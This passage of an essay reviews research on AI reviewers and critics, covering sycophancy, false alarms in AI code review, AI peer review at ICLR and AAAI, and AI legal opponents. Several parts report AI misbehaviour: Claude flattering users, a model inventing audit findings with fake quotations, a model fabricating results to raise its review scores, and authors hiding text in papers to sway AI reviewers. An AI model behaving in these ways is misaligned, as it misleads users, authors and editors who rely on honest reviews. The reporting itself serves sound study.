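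How a rebuttal is presented to the reviewer may also matter. In Ma and colleagues' study, presenting a note as the user's opinion reduced all four models' use of it by 7 to 15 percentage points. A review system could fetch the page the author cites and give it to the reviewer as a labeled source, separate from the author's message. This might help the reviewer judge the evidence on its merits, though nobody has tested it on rebuttals.

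Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback.

The comparison is between different conversations, so it doesn't show that pushback doubled the rate. People pushed back more often when discussing relationships, where they also tended to give only one side of the story. The classifier also considered whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude could fail that test only in conversations that contained a challenge.

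Anthropic identified ways people pushed back on Claude, such as criticizing its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for the model. Anthropic then tested the new models on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics.

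Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The published results also measure only sycophancy, so they don't show whether Opus 4.7 became less willing to accept a valid correction, the side effect that Ma and colleagues found in smaller models.

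## What false alarms cost

An author has to read each objection, work out whether it is right and decide what to do about it. A reviewer that flags everything leaves nearly all of this work to the author. The effects of false alarms are best documented in code review. Before a programmer's change goes into a shared project, colleagues comment on particular lines, and the programmer fixes the problems or explains why nothing needs fixing. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, calls a proposed change a pull request, and AI reviewers now comment on a great many pull requests.

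Developers leave many of these comments unanswered. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on Python projects. Developers left 15,652 of them unresolved, and only 1,056 of those received a reply. Some developers may have fixed the problem without replying. But someone who finds that most comments are wrong has good reason to stop reading them, and will then miss the correct ones.

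### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI designed the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, with this risk in mind. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, published the rule behind it. The reviewer should look for comments that maximize:

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct flag can save, for example, the time someone would have spent tracing the bug later. The code's author has to spend time checking each comment, whether or not it is right. A false alarm does further damage if, for instance, the author changes code that was fine.

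OpenAI gives no values for these terms, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a true flag saves 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If p is the probability that a flag is right, the average net saving in minutes is 60p − 10 − 15(1 − p), or 75p − 25. Flags save time overall only if more than a third of them are right. If a true flag saves 120 minutes, the net saving becomes 135p − 25, and the break-even point falls to about 19%.

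The hypothetical reviewer A from the opening section had a precision of about 30%. If each true flag saves 60 minutes, its average flag wastes about 3 minutes. If each true flag saves 120 minutes, its average flag saves about 15. With the harsher instruction, precision was about 16%, and the average flag wastes about 13 minutes at 60 minutes saved per true flag and between 3 and 4 minutes at 120.

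The reviewer could also object less readily. The table adds a version with the same sensitivity (a d′ of 2.12) but a higher threshold for objecting, and gives the total effect over the same 1,000 claims.

| | Harsher instruction | Original instruction | More reluctant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (c) | −0.42 | +0.22 | +1.06 |
| Flaws caught, out of 50 | 46 or 47 | 40 | 25 |
| Sound claims flagged, out of 950 | 247 | 95 | 16 |
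| Precision | about 16% | about 30% | about 61% |
| Result if a true flag saves 60 minutes | 64 hours lost | 6 hours lost | 14 hours saved |
| Result if a true flag saves 120 minutes | 18 hours lost | 34 hours saved | 39 hours saved |

The reluctant version does best in both cases, even though it misses half of the flaws. The original version does better only when a true flag saves more than about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

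Average precision can also hide many false alarms. Only about 4% of the extra flags from the harsher instruction are right, so they are worth checking only if each extra flaw they catch saves the author about ten hours. That is plausible for a security hole but not for a clumsy variable name.

The same reasoning applies to people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that if a test for people who check AI-assisted work scores only the errors they catch, it rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how many of those statements people wrongly change.

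The rule requires a decent estimate of each term, which is often hard to get. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, one model was almost as confident in its wrongful rejections as in its correct approvals, and a longer account of the assistant's checking shifted the threshold. The probability also depends on the kind of objection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* judged only about a third of mathematical flags on machine-learning papers to be correct, which is roughly the break-even point in the 60-minute example.

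Checking can take much longer than ten minutes. In a talk about the OpenAI reviewer, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments as wrong, then discovering after an hour of digging that the reviewer had been right. If checking a flag takes an hour, a flag that saves an hour isn't worth making, even when it is certain to be correct.

### How OpenAI traded detection for precision

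Trębacz and colleagues write that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments that developers would trust, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Developers can partly adjust this tradeoff by telling the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, or to share as many findings as possible, and each project can set its own guidelines.

GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run its code than when it saw only the changed lines. Further training on code review improved the results again. These changes made the reviewer better at telling real problems from false alarms, unlike a change of instructions that only moves the threshold for reporting a problem.

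OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. It is acceptable for these to be over-sensitive, because they are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and no programmer has to stop work to investigate a false alarm. They can also use extra information about the task to determine what the code was supposed to do, which a reviewer of real projects often has to guess. If the reviewer guesses wrong, someone has to investigate code that works as intended.

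Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training the reviewer that people see as a separate task. They warn that using one checker for both purposes could make it fail at both. For example, a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may write overly cautious code that frustrates its users.

### What authors do with the comments

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

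The 52.7% figure can't be taken as the reviewer's precision, because OpenAI was measuring its own product and a code change does not prove that the comment was right. An author may accept a harmless suggestion just to get the work approved, particularly when Codex can make the edit. An author who changes nothing may have postponed fixing a real bug. If the reviewer's precision were 52.7%, its average comment would easily clear both break-even points in the example.

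Independent figures vary greatly depending on what researchers count. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as resolved when someone marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub, which takes one click and requires no change to the code. By this measure, developers resolved 54.8% of comments from Codex, 67.2% from Cursor and 72.9% from GitHub Copilot.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) applied a much stricter test to comments that proposed specific replacement code in 300 projects. It counted a proposal as adopted only if the code became more like it and the change remained in the finished version. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 proposals from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people.

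Even that low figure does not measure precision. The team examined 383 rejected AI proposals that someone had replied to. The proposed code was wrong in 28.7% of them, but in 24.0% the developer had fixed the issue another way, so the reviewer had probably found a real problem.

Unresolved comments are just as ambiguous. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of such comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 112, the code was that way on purpose, often for reasons the reviewer couldn't see, and in 67 the reviewer was wrong. Being better at spotting bugs would not have prevented many of the 112 objections to intentional code, because the reviewer lacked knowledge of the project. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 32% likewise attributed incorrect AI feedback to missing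 knowledge that nobody had written down. The most common complaint, though, was that AI comments were incomplete, which 54% said happened at least half the time.

A comment takes less work to deal with if it includes a fix. Cynthia and colleagues found that replacement code was the strongest predictor that developers would act on a comment, and that they were less likely to act on long and complex comments. But asking a reviewer for more than a verdict can make it object more often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked for an explanation and a fix. The fuller prompt raised the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected by 5.4 percentage points, while the share of faulty programs they accepted fell only from 1.0% to 0.8%. Many of the rejected programs had real defects, so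 the true increase in false alarms is probably smaller.

It is harder to show that noisy comments damage a project. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. They then searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests from the AI-only group for words that suggest a serious issue, such as a crash or a security problem. In 60.2% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words. They concluded that noise contributes to abandonment, but they did not calculate this figure for the pull requests that succeeded. People may also have left the least promising work to the AI, which would explain some of the gap in merge rates.

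There is better evidence that AI reviews take up developers' attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the AI's comments but pull requests took longer on average to close.

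### What a clean review is worth

A reviewer can also miss most bugs even when most of its comments are rated useful. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) found that agents designed to identify every hidden problem can produce so much noise that the real problems are hard to spot. The November follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2*, shows the opposite failure. It tested nine systems on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known bug. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. The best systems found about a third.

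The test counts a valid suggestion about style as useful, so a reviewer could score well without finding any bugs. It also gives no credit on detection for other real bugs in the same pull request. Still, a satisfied author is weak evidence of a thorough review. Usefulness and detection can also rise together, as they did for all four models Pereira and colleagues tried when each model criticized and revised its own review before submitting it.

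Limiting the number of comments also protects the author's time. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, a reviewer gets credit only if the bug is among its five most serious findings. On 1,000 pull requests from public projects, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. The reviewers did considerably worse on private company code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The study did not check whether the other four comments were right, so it measures how many bugs a reviewer can find in five comments but not how many of those comments are false alarms.

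Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said this was already beginning to happen, though the number of bugs getting through did not yet suggest a big problem. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes now need later fixes.

A clean review may be only weak evidence that a change is sound. Suppose that one in five changes contains a serious bug and that the reviewer never flags a sound change. If the reviewer catches a third of the bugs, a change that passes without comment still has about a 14% chance of containing one. With a detection rate of 8.1%, the chance is 19%, barely below the 20% before review. With a rate of 71.9%, it falls to about 7%. Raising a reviewer's threshold to spare authors false alarms makes clean reviews more common but each one less reassuring,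 so the benefit is partly illusory if people then stop checking the changes themselves.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that coding agents can replace human inspection. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems that somebody has already described. SWE-bench does not measure whether agents can find unreported problems or how often they raise false alarms.

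### True but trivial objections

An objection can be correct and still not be worth raising. OpenAI's example is pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. Using the figures above, an objection that saves 15 minutes when right has to be right 83% of the time to break even, and one that saves less than 10 minutes never breaks even.

This problem arises on a large scale in reviews of scientific papers, because a reviewer can find an almost unlimited number of small faults in a long paper. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for ordinary conference reviews of 800 papers with long appendices. Each model then identified the section behind each weakness it listed. For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the weaknesses drew at least partly on the appendix,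 compared with 8.4% in human reviews from before AI assistance became widespread. The older GPT-5 stayed below 30%, so the heavier focus on the appendix came with models that read the whole paper more closely.

The 62% figure may overstate how trivial the reviews are. Only 14.2% of the weaknesses came from the appendix alone. The rest of the 62% also involved the main text, and some were cross-checks a good reviewer should make. One review pointed out that an equation in the main text weighted a term by a variable T, while the appendix gave the weight as 1.0. Others asked for more repeated runs, confidence intervals or significance tests, which a reviewer can request for nearly any paper.

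Ghosh and colleagues describe many of these points as valid but remote from the papers' main ideas, though they did not measure how many were correct or important. Their categories also give limited support for a contrast with human reviewers. Among criticisms involving the appendix, 1.7% of the human ones and 1.4% of the models' concerned the core idea. The clearest difference was in presentation, which was the subject of 32.2% of the human criticisms and 2.1% of the models'. People often complained that authors had moved an essential explanation to the appendix, a complaint the models hardly ever made.

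Missing code is another routine complaint. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 machine-learning papers. Complaints about the availability of code or data made up a larger share of the weaknesses listed by several models than of those listed by humans. The difference was 16.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 11.2 for Qwen3 235B. The models were prompted to consider reproducibility, which probably encouraged such comments. But Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 9B received the same prompt and were within about one point of the human reviewers, so the excess is not inevitable in AI review.

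An author can check this complaint in seconds, and it may well be true. Its main drawback is that it takes space from something more specific. All 12 models criticized writing quality less often than people did, by 5.3 to 11.8 points.

### The same objection several times

Journals and conferences use several reviewers partly because different people notice different faults. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how far this still holds. A model split each review into criticisms and matched those about the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review lists six problems, another lists eight, and they share two, the overlap is 33%.

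At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews made about as many criticisms as before (7.3 each, up from 7.2), but a third review added only 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. An author therefore answers slightly more repeated objections and learns of slightly fewer faults. An editor may also mistake the repetition for independent confirmation when the reviewers consulted the same model.

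The timing suggests that AI is partly responsible, but the study does not prove it. Gusev used a detector to flag reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. At the two latest conferences, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Having a model polish older human reviews raised their overlap by only 0.5 points, so similar wording explains little of the gap. However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected, or they may have agreed more often about genuine faults. Gusev did not assess whether the shared criticisms were correct.

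### Invented findings

An invented fault does harm without any benefit, and it can look exactly like a real one. In the test by Parekh and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro may never have opened the papers, yet it returned its audits in the requested table format. Each invented finding came with a page number, the supposed original text and an explanation. The researchers had planted absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and the model made up others in the same style. A reader could not have told which rows were genuine without opening the papers.

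The researchers used the free version of one model and ran each batch only once, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens. Their advice is still sensible. They recommend keeping batches small, giving the model the text instead of a link, and having software search the source for every quotation before anyone reads the report.

That search can't remove a mistaken objection that quotes the paper accurately. Litvak argues that measuring precision would require experts to verify every flag by hand, but OpenAI's experience suggests that even this would leave some doubt. The experienced engineers it hired to judge its reviewer's comments found it very hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code was not their own.

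## AI criticism in scientific peer review

Two large conferences have tried AI criticism on working scientists. ICLR 2025 used a model to criticize the reviews, and AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, used one to criticize the papers. Both trials recorded how people responded to the criticism, but not whether it was correct. A later study asked 45 scientists to judge correctness.

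### Questioning the reviewers at ICLR 2025

Authors often receive criticism that is too vague to act on, such as "not novel". *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompted reviewers to improve such comments. It checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted a few suggestions that only that reviewer and the program chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the suggestions. The system did not propose new objections to the paper.

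Five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced feedback on each peer review. Two read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions, a third merged the two lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking suggestions, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then checked, among other things, that the feedback was constructive and did more than restate the review. If the feedback failed twice, the system posted nothing.

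One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" After the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the comment easier to answer, but the model, not the reviewer, had written the new questions.

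The organizers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews could receive feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system posted suggestions on 18,946 reviews. It classified another 2,692 as needing none, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the first figure excludes reviewers whose reviews were already good enough. Even if none of those excluded reviewers had revised anything, 22.4% of the whole feedback group would have revised their reviews, so the suggestions prompted many revisions.

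The effects on the rest of the process were much smaller.

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the author's rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The difference in acceptances, which compares papers with no selected reviews to papers with at least one, was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer exchanges as a sign of engagement and suggest that clearer reviews gave authors more to respond to. But longer rebuttals are also more work for authors, and word counts don't measure whether that work was worthwhile.

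Reviews seem to have improved when reviewers followed most of the feedback. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's post on the conference's blog, presents this as feedback improving quality "in 89% of the cases". But the sample contained only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, while reviewers across the whole trial adopted about 18%.

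The trial also provides little evidence about correcting mistaken reviewers. The system could flag a misunderstanding only if it was certain and quoted the passage that proved it, so it rarely did, and nearly all of its suggestions were about vagueness.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the reviews together took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

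GPT-5 read each paper both as a PDF and as a plain-text conversion, because it had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. It then made five passes, which covered:

- the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim)
- its presentation
- its experiments
- the correctness of its mathematics and algorithms
- its significance compared with published work

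The model could run Python code for the experiments and correctness passes and search the web for the significance pass. It combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealing an author's identity, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

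Each review was clearly labeled as AI and appeared next to at least two human reviews. It contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject. Authors whose papers passed the first round could reply to the review.

Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. People rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. The table lists statements that drew more agreement for AI reviews than for human ones, and the size of the difference.

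| Statement about the review | Extra agreement for AI reviews |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions for the presentation | 0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions for the research design | 0.49 |
| It was thorough | 0.48 |
| It overemphasized minor issues | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors of its own | 0.22 |
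| It gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The reviews may therefore have helped authors revise more than they helped the committee decide.

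The survey was voluntary, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews are few for a conference of this size. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall differences partly depend on who answered. Biswas and colleagues found larger differences among authors than among committee members. Authors may have rated the AI reviews more favorably because the AI gave no score that could lead to rejection. But resentment over rejection can't fully explain the differences, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

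In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow grasp of the research field. One author, who otherwise praised the review, wrote that it "sometimes leaned toward exhaustive checklists". People who praised the reviews often cited the same thoroughness, as well as concrete advice on how to revise.

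A test with planted errors fits the main complaint. The full system found 64% of the 783 errors, while a single prompt found 43%. However, the full system found only 45% of the errors concerning significance. Its significance pass alone had found 53% of them, so some of that pass's correct objections never reached the final review.

### Whether the criticisms were correct

Survey respondents said the AI reviews found more technical errors and also made more of their own. An author can appreciate a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, so such ratings can't replace checking each criticism.

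Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested AI reviewers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026). They collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the published human reviews and the manuscript versions the human reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same versions, with access to supplementary files, any submitted code and a web search that blocked the publishers' sites. Scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

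The raters first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct and clearly stated, had a significance rating of 2, and were supported by enough evidence. The raters also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

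| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong or unclear roughly twice as often as the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human reviewer, while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer.

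The comparison may favor the models in some ways. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine and could point out typos and other small problems, which lower the average significance. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the models, but it also makes the models more likely to leave out minor complaints. The models also presented their criticisms in a fixed format with supporting quotations, which helps with the evidence rating and probably let the scientists recognize which criticisms came from a model.

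A later experiment suggests that the limit was not the main reason for the models' high ratings. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from the scientists' judgments, replaced the experts with an AI judge, and ran GPT-5.4 with limits of five and fifteen criticisms. Precision, the share of criticisms that passed all three tests, was 94% with the lower limit and 95% with the higher one. Raising the limit increased the share of the best-supported human criticisms that the model matched from 27% to 42%. The extra criticisms were apparently as good as the first ones, according to the AI judge.

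All 82 papers eventually appeared in selective journals. The study therefore can't show whether the models would recognize a paper that shouldn't be published.

The most common weakness the scientists identified, in 54 of 260 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The request was reasonable in general, but the expert explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps that material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments described criticism as too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

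In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had described something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues think the models lose track of details when they have to summarize long papers and many files.

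The models did especially well on checks that people rarely have time for, such as examining statistical assumptions and reading code. When reviewing a paper about a neural network for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the submitted code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of a central formula the researchers had used. No other reviewer had noticed. The expert was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

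About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct, so an AI review can find real faults that human reviewers miss. These criticisms were slightly less likely to be highly significant than the ones human reviewers had also made.

Each additional AI review adds less, because AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, and found that two models made the same point in 21% of the pairs, while two people did so in only 3%. Together, the three models commented on the same parts of a paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same objection as only 46% of them. Replacing all the human reviewers with models would therefore lose about half of the human criticisms.

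### How far human reviewers disagree

An AI reviewer that misses a human's criticism has not necessarily failed, because human reviewers also miss most of what their colleagues notice. In the same study, one human reviewer made only about 26% of another's criticisms, and a single model made almost the same share.

The scientists who rated the criticisms also disagreed. Two of them independently rated 908 criticisms and agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. When both considered it correct, they agreed on its significance, rated on a three-level scale, only 60% of the time. The models' advantage in significance therefore depends on ratings that experts often disagree about.

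Decisions about whole papers vary even more. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) add in *Review Arcade* that a paper rejected by the first committee had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the second. Rejections look more consistent partly because the conference rejects most papers.

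Hatzel and colleagues also examined 984 papers submitted to ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology. Different reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.31. The correlation was 0.21 for accepted papers and 0.41 for rejected ones, although the figure for rejected papers is based on just 26 of them. Reviewers may find it easier to agree that a paper is weak than on how good a strong one is.

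Matching human scores is a poor test of an AI reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best of five models missed the average human score by 0.70 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have missed by 0.64. The models predicted scores poorly, but this doesn't show whether their criticisms were sound.

A conference that relied on AI scores would give authors a reason to write for the AI. Hatzel and colleagues had a model revise papers for up to ten rounds in response to AI reviews. Some versions allowed only cosmetic changes, while another encouraged the model to get papers accepted by any means, including fabricating results. In the most successful setting, the scores of up to 35% of the papers rose significantly. Authors can also hide text in a paper to try to sway an AI reviewer. Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts because of this risk.

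### Finding errors and judging worth

Reviewers must judge whether a paper's question matters and whether its answer adds anything, because a paper without errors may still not be worth publishing. The written comments at AAAI-26 suggest that AI reviewers are weaker at this. Reviewing research proposals tests this judgment more directly because proposals have no results to check.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people read each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

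Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that they still held with strong confidence after the discussions. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. On those pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree 77% of the time.

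The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time when it used the most reasoning and 48% when it used the least. The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and the ranking of the others means little.

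One cause is that models gave too much weight to the question that prompted a proposal. They were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question, but their explanations suggest that this drove 42% of their choices between proposals written for the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. The second figure is very uncertain because there are so few pairs, but it suggests that part of the failure comes from how the test presents the proposals.

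Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the probabilities that models assigned, by up to 25 percentage points. An editor who asks a model to choose between two papers should therefore ask twice, switching the order the second time.

The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Their scores don't show which projects would have succeeded, so a model that predicted success better than they did would not score higher for it. *TASTE* also covers only one young field, in which experts have few settled results to guide them.

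Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and had them design experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts while using less computing time, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

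In Sherburn's test, a bad idea produces a bad result that the model can learn from before its next attempt, whereas in *TASTE* the model has to judge an idea without any feedback. A reviewer of a finished paper is somewhere in between, because it can examine the results but usually can't order another experiment.

A similar split appears in political science. In November 2026, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI-designed research with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

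## AI opponents for legal argument

The other side will look for weak points in a written legal submission, and the judges will ask about them at the hearing. A lawyer who finds a weakness first has time to get more evidence, narrow the claim or prepare an answer.

Lawyers rehearse in moot courts, practice hearings in which other people play the judges. According to Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm, Chief Justice John Roberts sometimes prepared with five to ten moot courts when he was an advocate. Ben Chagnon, an environmental lawyer quoted by Harvard Law School, looks for listeners who "won't automatically agree with you" but understand what the opposing lawyer will argue. Such listeners are expensive. Some litigants hire former judges, while lawyers with less money may practice alone with a stack of question cards.

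In *The cold-eye advantage*, Gusdorff (2026) argues that a team that has worked on a case for months stops noticing its gaps, and that hierarchy and personal relationships make people reluctant to reopen settled decisions. Gusdorff recommends giving a model a narrow task and a skeptical reader's point of view, such as finding the shortest path to denying a motion, because a model asked to validate an argument will do so. The article offers no measurements to support this practical advice.

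A mistaken objection can also be more useful in law than in science. A reviewer that misreads an equation in a scientific paper mostly wastes the author's time. But if a model misreads a contract, a judge might misread it the same way, and the lawyer would need an answer. The value of an objection depends partly on how likely someone is to raise it in court. But lawyers have limited time to prepare, and they can seriously harm their case by weakening a sound argument to satisfy a bad objection.

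### A tool that attacks the draft

Larissa Meredith-Flister, a competition-law solicitor in London, built a free tool called Opposing Counsel. It is a "skill", a file of instructions that a general assistant such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini follows to do a particular job. Its performance therefore depends heavily on the model that runs it.

The lawyer first supplies a legal argument, a draft submission, a witness statement or a single paragraph. The tool then asks questions suited to the document, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments*. Questions about a witness statement concern gaps and inconsistencies in the evidence, while those about a skeleton argument, the written outline that an English advocate gives the court before a hearing, might concern causation. Version 0.1.0 of the instructions has no step for asking questions, so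 the questions may come from another version or from the assistant itself.

The instructions, which Meredith-Flister published in *Opposing Counsel*, then call for an attack in up to six parts:

- the single most effective way to defeat the argument, in two to four sentences
- the argument restated without rhetoric, so that its assumptions and logical leaps are visible
- the main lines of attack, such as misstated law, missing evidence or internal contradictions, with the reason each one matters legally
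- the reaction of a skeptical judge, including the question that would be hardest to answer
- three to five short points that an opponent could use in oral argument
- whatever the argument avoids mentioning

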